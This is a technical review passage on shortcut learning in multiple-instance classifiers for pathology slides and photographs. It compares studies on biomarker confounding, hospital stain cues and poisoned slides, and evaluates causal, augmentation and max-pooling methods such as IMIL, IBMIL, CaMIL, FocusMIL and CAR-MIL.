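Dawood and colleagues measured which biomarkers tend to occur together or exclude each other, then calculated a trained model's AUC separately for patients with the same status on a related biomarker. They also grouped patients by tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tumour looks, and by the tumour's overall mutation burden. They also used permutation tests, which compare a result with results from randomly shuffled labels.

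Two of the study's models, CLAM and the graph-based SlideGraph, classified bags of patches. A reviewer asked whether the problem was specific to these designs, so the researchers added classifiers based on TITAN, a foundation model trained on 330,000 slides that represents a whole slide as a single vector. Their replies appear in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* for the study.

The AUC for MSI fell substantially when the researchers separated patients by BRAF status, and they found a similar pattern for BRAF when they separated patients by MSI status. Other biomarkers had the same problem. The table gives AUCs for mutations in the gene TP53 in endometrial cancer. The researchers trained the models on one collection of slides, TCGA, and tested them both there and on another collection, CPTAC:

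| Classifier using TITAN vectors | TCGA, all | TCGA, high-grade | CPTAC, all | CPTAC, high-grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, one biomarker | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Small network, several biomarkers | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Testing only on high-grade tumours lowered the AUC by 0.06 to 0.14. Testing on CPTAC lowered it by 0.12 to 0.24, though differences in slide preparation between laboratories may account for part of that drop.

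Another TP53 model had an AUC of 0.70 on high-grade tumours in TCGA but only 0.36 on those in CPTAC, which is worse than guessing. Dawood and colleagues attribute this to grade, because TP53 mutations are more frequent in high-grade tumours than in lower-grade ones in TCGA, but less frequent in CPTAC. Grade could explain a drop across all tumours, but a model that relied on grade alone would score 0.5 when every tumour is high-grade. Either another feature had the opposite association with TP53 in CPTAC, or the group was small and the result was partly chance. The TITAN classifiers didn't show a reversal on high-grade CPTAC tumours.

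A lower score within a subgroup can have other causes too. For breast cancer, the researchers trained a separate TP53 model for each grade, and the AUC fell from 0.84 to about 0.73. These models couldn't benefit from differences between grades, but each also had fewer patients to learn from. A model that detects only the biomarker might still do worse on low-grade tumours if the biomarker's signs are fainter there.

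One reviewer suspected that population differences explained the results. The researchers repeated the breast cancer analysis on the 717 White patients alone. The AUC for oestrogen receptor status still fell from 0.85 overall to 0.66 among grade 1 tumours, so race is an unlikely explanation.

According to the University of Warwick's statement about the study, *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology*, the models scored just over 80% on certain tasks, while tumour grade alone scored about 75%. Pathologists already assess grade, so the gain over existing information may be small. Similar scores don't prove that a model relies on grade, because two methods can be right about different patients. A better test of how much a model adds is whether combining its score with grade improves on the prediction from grade alone.

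### Tumours with only one of the two changes

Gustav and colleagues trained a transformer on bags of patches from 731 patients with colorectal cancer and tested it on 645 others. It predicted several biomarkers at once, with an AUC of 0.93 for MSI and 0.78 for BRAF.

They then sorted the test patients by MSI and mutation status. The BRAF scores tended to follow the MSI scores, so they were mostly right for tumours with both changes or neither, and often wrong for tumours with only one. For example, a tumour with MSI and mucus but no BRAF mutation got a high BRAF score. One would expect these errors from a model that relies on a contextual cue.

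The model had probably learned a little more than that. Among patients without MSI, its AUCs for mutations were between 0.60 and 0.70, which is low but better than chance.

Gustav and colleagues also trained a version without MSI as a target. The AUC for BRAF barely changed, falling from 0.83 to 0.82 in one group of patients and from 0.77 to 0.76 in another. The signs of MSI were still visible in the slides and still accompanied the BRAF label, so the model could learn them without MSI labels.

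Raju and Bameta gave their model labels for all four combinations of BRAF and MSI, again using bags. The model ranked a tumour with both changes above a tumour with neither 94% of the time, but above a tumour with MSI alone only 64% of the time. Its overall AUC for finding tumours with both changes was still 0.91, because 375 of the 413 other tumours had neither.

### The hospital as a cue

A cue can also come from the hospital that prepared the slide. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, classified single patches rather than bags, using images from two hospitals in Camelyon17, a breast cancer metastasis dataset. Patches from one hospital were pinker and those from the other more purple. In the training data, 98% of the healthy patches came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous ones from the other.

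The network classified 198 of the 200 validation patches correctly. Only four of the 200 were exceptions to the link between hospital and diagnosis, two of each kind, and the network got both patches of one kind wrong. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of hospital and diagnosis, its accuracy was 55.3% overall and only 9.2% on the worst combination. It had classified all 16 exceptions in the training set correctly, so it had probably memorised them.

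The 98% association was artificial, but Delzer and Bender point out that a similar one could arise if one hospital mainly screened healthy people and the other specialised in treating cancer. They also tested a dataset of single ovarian follicles. The number of cell layers determines whether a follicle is growing, but growing follicles also tend to be larger, and they did not strengthen this natural cue. The network classified 84.5% of the test images correctly overall and 48.1% in the worst group.

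Slide classifiers can inherit hospital cues from the foundation models that supply their patch vectors. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a test across 34 medical centres in which 20 foundation models were persistently sensitive to non-biological differences. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a finding that ten foundation models encoded the medical centre more strongly than the type of cancer. A classifier may not use this information even when its vectors contain it.

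*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) tested whether classifiers use information about the medical centre when labelling whole slides, which are bags. As the correlation between medical centre and label increased, most combinations of foundation model and pooling became much less accurate. The foundation models CONCH and KEEP, which learned from text as well as images, remained robust on breast cancer slides. Attention pooling was also generally more robust, but it isn't reliable protection, since it relied entirely on the poison in Raff and Holt's presence test.

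### Companion objects in photographs

Researchers often train a model on labels for whole photographs and then use it to mark where the labeled object is. Rails appear with trains in many photographs, so a model trained to recognize trains may mark the train and the rails together, or only the rails.

Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, describe this problem for backgrounds and objects that appear together. They add that in video recognition, models trained with such weak labels tend to rely on the background or parts of objects instead of the action.

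A common measure of localisation divides the overlap between the marked region and the true region by the total area they cover. Suppose a train covers 20,000 pixels and the rails cover 10,000. A model that marks both scores 20,000/30,000, or 0.67, which passes the usual threshold of 0.5. A model that marks only the rails scores 0. Both models correctly classify the photograph as containing a train, so accuracy on whole photographs can't distinguish them from a model that marks only the train. A photograph of an empty track can show whether rails alone are enough for a model to predict a train.

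### Adding harmless content to evade a detector

In computer security, an attacker may change the context on purpose. Raff and Holt mention "good word" attacks, which add irrelevant content to a malicious item to get it past a detector. They note that this has worked on deployed anti-virus software.

The attack works when a detector treats harmless content as evidence of safety. Suppose a detector scores each part of a file and flags the file if the average is at least 0.4. A file with one malicious part that scores 0.9 and one harmless part that scores 0.1 has an average of 0.5, so the detector flags it. If the attacker adds eight more harmless parts that also score 0.1, the average falls to 0.18 and the detector no longer flags the file, even though the malicious part still scores 0.9.

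A detector that took the maximum would give both versions a score of 0.9. Any monotone model, meaning one whose score can't fall when instances are added, resists the attack in the same way.

A monotone model only prevents attackers from lowering its score by adding content. An attacker can still disguise the malicious part. If the model has learned to rely on something that usually accompanies malicious code, the attacker may only have to leave that out. Someone could also add suspicious content to a harmless file to cause a false alarm. The model also can't use genuine evidence of safety, such as a trusted developer's signature, to lower its score.

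### When context is real evidence

Gustav and colleagues don't consider it a mistake for a model to use the signs of MSI. They call these signs "an integrated phenotype rather than a confounder", meaning that the tissue's appearance reflects MSI and its accompanying mutations together. The biology supports this to some extent, because when a BRAF mutation leads to the loss of MLH1, the resulting signs of MSI are partly an effect of the mutation.

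Such evidence can also help a laboratory with limited capacity decide which tumours to test first. Among Raju and Bameta's 443 patients, a perfect MSI detector would flag 57, of whom 30 (53%) have a BRAF mutation, compared with 9% of all patients. The detector would not replace BRAF testing, because it would miss 11 of the 41 mutations.

Dawood and colleagues object that the two biomarkers call for different treatments. MSI predicts a response to immune checkpoint inhibitors, while doctors treat BRAF V600E-mutated tumours with BRAF inhibitors combined with other drugs. A model that can't tell the two apart could have a high AUC and still lead a doctor to the wrong drug. It also adds little once the laboratory has measured MSI, because it bases its BRAF score on information the doctor already has.

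The association can also differ between clinics. A hereditary cancer clinic, for example, may see many patients with Lynch syndrome. If 10% of its tumours with a BRAF mutation and 50% of those without one had MSI, a perfect MSI detector would have an AUC of 0.3 for BRAF mutation, by the formula for a cue rule.

The signs of MSI are therefore reasonable evidence for deciding whom to test, as long as the association holds, but a model that relies on them can't be said to detect the mutation itself. A hospital's tint is harder to defend, even for deciding whom to test. If most of a hospital's patients have cancer, the tint is evidence of cancer, but the doctors there already know which hospital the slides come from, so the tint doesn't help them tell which of their patients have it.

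### Choosing a test that fits the claim

If the claim is only that a model can prioritise patients at the hospitals that supplied its training data, new patients from those hospitals are a suitable test, with tumour grade as a baseline. The data has to be split by patient. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* notes that a prostate biopsy commonly yields 10 to 12 tissue cores. If some of a patient's slides are in the training set and others are in the test set, the model can score well by recognising the patient. The researchers should also report how many mutations the model misses at the threshold the hospital would use, because AUC doesn't show this.

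Testing whether a model works at other hospitals requires slides from hospitals that contributed nothing to training. *nnMIL* (2025) developed a bag classifier on Camelyon16 slides from two hospitals, tested it on Camelyon17 slides from five, and reported accuracy separately for each of the five. Two of the five had also supplied the Camelyon16 slides, so only three were new to the model. Averaging over all five would mix results from familiar and new hospitals.

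Success at a new hospital still doesn't prove that a model detects the target. If BRAF mutations and MSI occur together just as often there, a model that detects MSI will predict BRAF mutations as well as before. Dawood and colleagues warn that such associations can raise or lower a model's AUC on outside data, and recommend reporting how often biomarkers occur together in both the training and the test data.

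To support the claim that a model detects the target itself, researchers need bags in which the target and the cue occur separately. They can make these bags for some cues. For example, scanning the same slide on two machines leaves the tissue and the label unchanged, so any consistent difference in the model's score comes from the scanning.

Researchers can't add a BRAF mutation to a slide, so they have to find patients who have the mutation without MSI, or MSI without the mutation. Dawood and colleagues advise including such patients in studies where possible, but they can be scarce. Raju and Bameta's data contain only 11 tumours with the mutation but no MSI, and 375 with neither. For a model that performs at chance, an AUC calculated from these tumours has a standard error of about 0.09, so even a score of 0.65 would not be clearly better than chance. Reducing the standard error to 0.03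 would take about nine times as many patients, or roughly 4,000 with the same mix of tumours.

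## Training methods meant to remove reliance on context

Bags that contain the target without the cue, or the cue without the target, are useful for training as well as testing. In the spoon example, if every training photograph has both objects or neither, four simple rules fit all the labels. The two missing kinds of photograph separate them:

| Added photograph | Label | "Spoon" | "Fork" | "Spoon or fork" | "Spoon and fork" |
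|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork without a spoon | Negative | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Spoon without a fork | Positive | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

Either addition excludes "fork", but it takes both to exclude everything except "spoon".

Adding only one kind of counterexample can favour a wrong rule. In the running example of 1,000 bags, 25 negative bags contain the cue and 25 positive bags lack it. Adding 450 more negative bags with the cue lowers the cue rule's accuracy from 95% to 66%, but raises that of "target and cue" from 97.5% to 98.3%. If 450 positive bags without the cue are also added, the cue rule's accuracy is 50%, and "target and cue" and "target or cue" are each 75% accurate.

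When the cue is part of the target, as a 3 is part of "a 9 beside a 3", the useful addition to the training data is a negative row that contains both digits but not next to each other.

### Selecting, editing and recombining bags

Researchers may already have some of these bags and only need to select them. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* varied the association between hospital and label in its training sets while keeping the number of slides fixed. It measured the association with Cramér's V, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if the association is perfect, and always tested on slides with a V of 0. Accuracy was better when the training set had a low V, and the fixed number of slides rules out more data as the reason.

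The running example has a V of 0.9. Discarding bags until V reaches 0 would leave only 100 of the 1,000, because there are only 25 bags of each of the two kinds of exception. Counting each of these 50 bags 19 times would also bring V to 0 and would keep all the bags, but a large network could then memorise the 50 exceptions.

Editing images can supply more exceptions to a shortcut, though some edits require knowing where the target is. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation* (2025) describes two edits for ordinary photographs. One removes the object and keeps the background, which changes the label, and the other alters only the background, which leaves the label the same. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists similar techniques for medical images, such as masking the region that contains the cue or swapping the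 cue between training examples. Removing the target from a slide would require someone to outline the tumour, which bag labels are meant to make unnecessary, but swapping the tints of two slides doesn't require an outline.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) gives good evidence that this approach works, though on single images rather than bags. The experiment tests whether a classifier for effusion (fluid around the lungs) relies on the view from which the X-ray was taken. It uses an image generator to change the view and measures how often the classifier's prediction changes, at ten levels of correlation between view and effusion, from 0.50 to 0.95. As the correlation rose, the AUC on the edited images fell towards chance, while the AUC on the originals declined more gradually.

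Adding edited images to the training data reduced reliance on the view without making the classifier worse at detecting effusion. The comparison included a classifier trained on randomly duplicated images and one trained with conventional image augmentation. The researchers used different generators for the training images and the test. With a single generator, a classifier could have seemed robust merely because it had learned to handle that generator's edits.

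Training can also recombine instances from different bags. Under the standard assumption, merging two negative bags gives a negative bag, and a positive bag stays positive whatever is added to it. Merging negative bags into positive ones can therefore break the link between a cue and the negative label. In Raff and Holt's presence test, this would produce positive training bags that contain poison, without anyone having to identify the poison instance. The rule "no poison" would misclassify all of these bags.

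A cue that accompanies the positive label is harder to deal with. If the target is a spoon and the cue is a fork, making a negative photograph with a fork means taking the fork from a positive photograph without the spoon, which requires knowing which object is the target. *SlideMix* (2026) uses a fine-tuned vision-language model to find the label-relevant regions of a slide before mixing slides. Such a model could in principle identify the target, but if it classified the cue as part of the target, the mixed slides would preserve the cue.

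Other methods mix only bags with the same label. *Contrastive Cross-Bag Augmentation for Multiple Instance Learning-based Whole Slide Image Classification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes patches from all training slides with the same label as a given slide. It adds some to the slide and blends the vectors of others with those of the slide's own patches. Together with two extra losses that bring similar vectors closer, this raised DSMIL's AUC from 0.873 to 0.932 on Camelyon16 and from 0.897 to 0.937 on breast cancer slides.

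These results come from ordinary test slides, and there is little reason to expect such mixing to remove a shortcut. In the running example, merging pairs of bags with the same label would put the cue in 99.75% of positive bags and 9.75% of negative bags, and the cue rule would still be exactly 95% accurate. Zhang and colleagues mention that adding patches from other tumour slides also leaves the model with fewer examples of slides that contain little tumour, and they introduced the extra losses to compensate.

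### The backdoor formula

Causal methods usually keep the training bags and try to correct for their context. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the label and $c$ a context, such as a scene or a hospital. The ordinary prediction is an average over contexts:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_c P(Y \mid X, c)\, P(c \mid X).$$

The backdoor formula changes only the weights:

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_c P(Y \mid X, c)\, P(c).$$

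The notation $do(X)$ means setting $X$ rather than observing it. Each context then counts according to how common it is overall, rather than among inputs like this one.

In the laid-table example, the two scenes are equally common, and a spoon appears in 97.4% of photographs of laid tables and 2.6% of the others, with or without a fork. Among photographs with a fork, 97.4% show a laid table, so the ordinary probability of a spoon is

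$$0.974 \times 0.974 + 0.026 \times 0.026 \approx 0.95 .$$

The backdoor formula gives the two scenes equal weight:

$$0.5 \times 0.974 + 0.5 \times 0.026 = 0.50 .$$

The formula also gives 0.50 for photographs without a fork, so it correctly implies that adding a fork does not affect whether there is a spoon.

The calculation requires knowing which scene each photograph shows. Like ordinary training, it also requires exceptions to the association, so the data must include photographs with and without forks in both scenes. If every fork in the data were on a laid table, no one could estimate how often a spoon accompanies a fork elsewhere.

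*The Role of Graph-based MIL and Interventional Training* (2025) points out that confounders may not be observable. Another approach, invariant risk minimisation, aims to learn features that predict the label in several environments, such as different hospitals. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* notes that this method assumes the causal mechanism stays constant while the spurious correlation varies. The method would therefore not separate BRAF mutations from MSI if the two occurred together equally often at every hospital.

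### Selecting patches relative to their slide

Interventional MIL (IMIL), introduced by Lin and colleagues in 2022, trains a classifier for individual patches. Every patch starts with the label of its slide. Training then alternates between updating the classifier and selecting the patches to keep for the next update.

During the updates, random changes to the colour, size and cropping of each patch make patches from the same slide look less alike. Lin and colleagues call this a physical intervention, because it imitates taking the patches from slides with different contexts. For the selection, the method divides each patch's score by the average for its slide:

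$$E_j = \frac{S_j}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} S_k},$$

where $S_j$ is a running average of patch $j$'s scores over the training rounds. A patch with a score of 0.3 on a slide that averages 0.15 gets an $E$ of 2, while one with a score of 0.9 on a slide that averages 0.8 gets only about 1.1. The method discards another 5% of all patches in each round, starting with those that have the lowest $E$, and stops when the lowest remaining values are close to 1.

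If a tint multiplies every score on a slide by the same amount, the division cancels its effect. The division doesn't cancel a cue that appears in only a few instances. For example, a fork with a high score stands out from the rest of its photograph as much as a spoon would.

The experiments make it possible to separate the effects of selection and augmentation. These are the AUCs for classifying patches from DigestPath, a set of colon tissue images, and from Camelyon16:

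| Training | DigestPath | DigestPath, augmented | Camelyon16 | Camelyon16, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every patch keeps its slide's label | 0.885 | 0.911 | 0.724 | 0.738 |
| IMIL's selection | 0.882 | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.802 |

Selection alone made little difference. Augmentation helped in both datasets, and the two together worked much better than either alone on Camelyon16.

Part of the benefit of augmentation doesn't depend on training with bags, since a classifier trained on the correct label for every patch also improved, by 0.032 on DigestPath and 0.049 on Camelyon16. Among the individual augmentations, random colour changes mattered most for the two methods in the table but were unimportant for the classifier trained on patch labels. This suggests that models trained with slide labels had been using the stain. However, the test patches came from the same datasets as the training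 patches, so the experiment didn't measure what happens when the stain no longer predicts the label.

Random colour changes also can't remove a cue that isn't a colour. And if a colour is real evidence, the model may lose it.

### Contexts found by clustering

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) applied the backdoor formula to whole bags in *Interventional Bag Multi-Instance Learning On Whole-Slide Pathological Images*. They describe a dataset in which positive slides are mostly pink and negative ones mostly purple. Their method, IBMIL, is not given a list of contexts such as color, so it has to estimate them.

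IBMIL first trains an ordinary MIL model and collects the pooled vector of each training slide. The K-means algorithm groups similar vectors into eight clusters, and the average vector of each cluster, $m_i$, represents one context. IBMIL then trains the model again with these averages as an extra input to the classifier $c$:

$$\hat{y} = c\Big(z \oplus \tfrac{1}{8} \sum_{i=1}^{8} \alpha_i m_i\Big).$$

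Here $z$ is the slide's pooled vector and $\oplus$ joins two vectors end to end. The share $\alpha_i$ is larger when $z$ resembles $m_i$ according to a learned similarity measure, and the factor of 1/8 gives every context the same probability.

In the backdoor formula, the weight of a context doesn't depend on the bag, but here a pink slide can receive mostly pink contexts. The cluster averages are fixed and the shares depend only on $z$, so the prediction is still a function of $z$ alone. If $z$ contains the tint, the classifier can use it, and doing so lowers the training loss as much as before.

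The clusters also may not capture the harmful cue. K-means separates the slides by whatever makes their pooled vectors differ most. This might be the stain, but it might also be the tissue type or the diagnosis, which the model has just learned to predict. A pen mark on a few patches might barely change the pooled vector.

Lin and colleagues also clustered the slides of each class separately and found no obvious difference in performance. They suggest that the contexts could be independent of class, or that the pooled vectors already separate the classes. If the second is true, most clusters contain only one label, which leaves little to compare within each context.

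On ordinary test sets, IBMIL raised the AUC in all 24 combinations of three encoders, four MIL models and two datasets. The largest gain was 0.074, for TransMIL on Camelyon16. The gains were usually smaller for encoders trained on strongly augmented images. But these test sets can't show whether the models relied less on context.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *From Correlation to Causation*, tested IBMIL on the Camelyon16 slides poisoned with a stronger green channel. Adding IBMIL to DTFD-MIL, an attention-based model that splits each slide into smaller bags, lowered its test AUC from 0.010 to 0.000. CATTMIL, another causal method, scored 0.354, lower than the 0.377 of DSMIL, the model it was built on.

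This is a hard test for causal adjustment because every normal training slide contains the poison and no tumour slide does. Even a correct backdoor calculation would have had no exceptions to learn from. IBMIL might do better with a weaker association, but its results at new hospitals aren't encouraging. When Liu and colleagues trained on three of the hospitals in Camelyon17 and tested on the other two, DTFD-MIL had an AUC of 0.819 and IBMIL 0.822. With a stronger encoder, DTFD-MIL had 0.945 and IBMIL 0.941.

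### Front-door adjustment

Chen, Sun and Zhao (2024), in *CaMIL*, avoid having to identify the contexts. They use front-door adjustment, which relies on a mediator $Z$ that transmits the whole effect of $X$ on $Y$. The context may affect $Z$ only through $X$. The formula is

$$P(Y \mid do(X = x)) = \sum_z P(z \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(Y \mid z, x')\, P(x').$$

In CaMIL, $X$ stands for the patch vectors and $Z$ for the pooled vector. The inner sum combines one slide's pooled vector with patches $x'$ from all the slides. To make this computation feasible, CaMIL takes up to 4,000 patches from each training slide, groups them into eight clusters and averages each cluster. It then adds a weighted mixture of these averages to the classifier's input. IBMIL does a similar calculation, but CaMIL clusters patches instead of slides and updates the clusters throughout training.

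The front-door formula treats everything that passes from $X$ through $Z$ as a genuine effect. The pooled vector may also record a pink tint in the patches, and the formula doesn't separate the effect of the tint from that of a tumour. The model also calculates $Z$ directly from $X$, so the training data never combine the pooled vector of one slide with the patches of another and can't show what the label would be for such a combination. The network has to extrapolate, and its prediction is again a function of the original pooled vector.

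CaMIL improved most scores on ordinary test sets. It raised DTFD-MIL's accuracy on Camelyon16 from 80.6% to 86.1% and its AUC from 0.788 to 0.856. In a direct comparison based on DSMIL, CaMIL had higher accuracy than IBMIL (82.2% versus 81.4%) but lower AUC (0.824 versus 0.839). Chen and colleagues didn't test CaMIL with the cue and target separated, and Liu and colleagues didn't include it in their poisoned-slide test.

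Later work has tried to estimate the context more directly. *C²MIL* (2025), a method for predicting survival from slides, attempts to separate bias from tissue content before applying the backdoor formula. It also selects parts of the patch graph that it treats as causal. Separating bias from content remains difficult because no one has labeled which features are bias.

### Max pooling with an information bottleneck

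Liu and colleagues propose FocusMIL, which restricts the rules a model can learn. Like mi-Net, it scores each patch separately and takes the maximum. Liu and colleagues attribute mi-Net's poor results on new slides to the model memorising individual training patches.

To discourage this, FocusMIL limits how much information about each patch reaches the classifier. The encoder turns a patch $x$ into a probability distribution $q(v \mid x)$ over 35 numbers, and the classifier receives a random draw from it. The loss for a slide is

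$$\ell = -\log p(Y \mid v^{*}) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(v \mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\,\big],$$

where $v^{*}$ belongs to the patch with the highest score. The KL term, which covers all the patches, measures how far each distribution is from a standard normal distribution. If the two were identical, every patch would look the same to the classifier. The penalty therefore makes it costly to preserve details that don't improve the prediction. FocusMIL also trains on three slides at a time, so that one badly chosen patch has less influence on each update.

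The AUCs on three kinds of test data were as follows, using an encoder trained on ordinary photographs:

| Model | Camelyon16 | Poisoned Camelyon16 | New hospitals in Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 0.805 | 0.007 | 0.788 |
| mi-Net | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.507 |
| CausalMIL | 0.809 | 0.808 | 0.510 |
| FocusMIL | 0.871 | 0.868 | 0.872 |

The poison hardly affected any of the three models that take a maximum, and FocusMIL's advantage over mi-Net was about the same with or without it. The resistance to poison therefore comes from taking the maximum, while FocusMIL's other changes improve tumour recognition.

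However, taking the maximum wasn't enough at new hospitals. mi-Net and CausalMIL did no better than guessing there, and neither did FocusMIL when Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0. Raising $\beta$ to 0.001 increased FocusMIL's AUC from 0.512 to 0.877, but a $\beta$ of 1 removed too much information and the AUC fell to 0.628.

A better encoder removed most of these differences. With vectors from a pathology model, the AUCs at the new hospitals were 0.926 for attention pooling, 0.944 for mi-Net and 0.953 for FocusMIL. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the augmentation used to train that encoder, though it was also trained on pathology images. For attention pooling, changing the encoder helped more than switching to FocusMIL.

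Liu and colleagues also claim that max pooling isolates the causal features of a tumour. Their theorem assumes that every stain, scanner effect and kind of normal tissue found in positive slides also occurs in negative ones. A model with zero training loss therefore can't predict cancer from any of these alone.

In effect, the assumption is that some negative bags contain the cue, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn a shortcut if none do. They consider it realistic because each hospital in the Camelyon datasets supplied both tumour and normal slides. But the theorem requires only one negative slide with the cue, and in practice a network may not reach zero loss, or may reach it by memorising that slide.

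The theorem's conclusion, that patch scores depend only on causal content, is also too strong. Suppose every positive training slide has at least one tumour patch in sharp focus, as well as some blurred ones, and negative slides have both sharp and blurred patches. A model that gives a high score only to sharp tumour patches would fit every training slide, even though its scores depend on focus. It would then miss the tumour on any slide where all the tumour patches were blurred. The proof excludes rules that score a patch highly just for being sharp, but not rules that require the patch to be sharp and contain tumour.

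Some features occur almost only with tumours, such as the dense fibrous tissue that can form around them. A model that uses this tissue still hasn't isolated the tumour, but Liu and colleagues argue that using it is harmless if its distribution is similar in the training and test data. They note that pathologists use such signs as well.

### Training two sets of attention weights

CAR-MIL, published in September 2026, changes how a model learns its attention weights by adding a second attention branch. Both branches receive the same patch vectors and share a classifier, but each produces its own attention weights. The main branch makes the prediction, while the second learns a small change in attention that would undermine that prediction.

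Let $F$ be the class scores from the main branch, $F'$ those from the second branch, and $\Delta = F - F'$. Let $s_j$ and $s'_j$ be the raw attention scores for instance $j$. For a bag with correct class $y$, the three losses are

$$\ell_{\text{class}} = -\log \hat{p}_y, \qquad \ell_{\text{diff}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \ne y} e^{\Delta_k - \Delta_y}\Big), \qquad \ell_{\text{near}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} |s_j - s'_j| .$$

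Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses. The first is the ordinary classification loss. The second is low when the main branch supports the correct class more strongly than the second branch does. The third keeps the two sets of raw attention scores close together, and a variant of the method measures their closeness by cosine similarity instead.

In the three-instance bag from the section on testing, instances A, B and C had scores of 2, 6 and −4 and attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which gave the bag a score of 2. If the second branch uses weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, its score is 0. With the score of the other class fixed at 0, $\ell_{\text{diff}}$ is 0.69 when the branches agree and falls to 0.13 with these weights. The average change in raw attention is 0.60.

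Chraki and colleagues show that, for small changes, adjusting the instances with the largest absolute value of $a_k(g_k - F)$ alters the prediction most efficiently. This quantity is 0 for A, 1.2 for B and −1.2 for C. A's weight therefore stays the same, even though A has the most attention, and the second branch should shift attention from B to C.

CAR-MIL can make attention a better guide to what the model uses without making the model use the true target, because none of its three losses identifies that target. For example, if a model recognises photographs with spoons by their forks, the main branch can attend to the fork and the second branch to a plate. The predictions will differ as required, and all three losses can be low.

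The results on digit bags fit this description. In the table below, the two-sided score measures how well the weights identify both supporting and opposing digits:

| Model | Adjacent Pairs: bag AUC | Two-sided score | Four Bags: bag AUC | Two-sided score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 0.857 | 0.615 | 0.991 | 0.531 |
| TransMIL | 0.946 | 0.617 | 0.995 | 0.519 |
| CAR-MIL | 0.941 | 0.846 | 0.996 | 0.897 |

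On Adjacent Pairs, CAR-MIL classified bags about as well as TransMIL and much better than attention pooling. Its attention weights were also much more informative than those of either model. On Four Bags, CAR-MIL and attention pooling both scored 0.868 for supporting digits, so the whole improvement in the two-sided score came from opposing digits, partly because CAR-MIL has a second set of weights for opposing evidence.

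CAR-MIL has a smaller advantage over attention pooling applied to each digit separately, which scored 0.785 on Adjacent Pairs and 0.877 on Four Bags. Neither dataset has a cue that correlates with the label in training but not at test.

The experiments on slides measured ordinary classification on five datasets. CAR-MIL generally matched or slightly exceeded the other models. Its largest improvements over attention pooling were on two difficult tasks. The better of its two variants raised the AUC for predicting TP53 mutations in lung cancer from 0.740 to 0.781 and balanced accuracy on seven types of breast tissue from 38.2% to 43.1%.

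On Camelyon16, Chraki and colleagues also checked whether attention identified tumour patches. CAR-MIL scored 0.948, compared with 0.932 for attention pooling and 0.954 for ACMIL, another attention-based model. Adding the second branch to TransMIL raised its score only from 0.282 to 0.326. When the researchers removed patches in order of importance, CAR-MIL's confidence fell steadily. This suggests that its predictions depend on the patches it ranks highly, but a model that relies on a cue could also pass this test.

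### Which wrong rules each method can exclude

The table compares the methods by which rules they can exclude and by whether researchers have tested them with the cue and target separated. It leaves out the staged training of a position branch, which addresses a model's failure to use arrangement.

| Method | Wrong rules it can exclude | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adding negative bags with the cue | "Cue" and "target or cue" | Edited chest X-rays reduced reliance on a cue in a separated test, but on single images |
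| Adding positive bags without the cue | "Cue" and "target and cue" | Same experiment |
| Mixing bags with the same label | None in particular | Higher AUC on ordinary test slides |
| IMIL | Rules based on colours that augmentation varies, or on effects shared by a whole slide | Better patch classification on ordinary test data |
| IBMIL | None guaranteed | Higher AUC on ordinary test slides, but 0.000 on poisoned slides |
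| CaMIL | None guaranteed | Mostly higher scores on ordinary test slides |
| FocusMIL | "No cue"; also "cue" if enough negative bags contain it | AUC of 0.868 on poisoned slides, where the cue accompanied negative training bags |
| CAR-MIL | None guaranteed | Better attention weights on digit bags, with no separated test |
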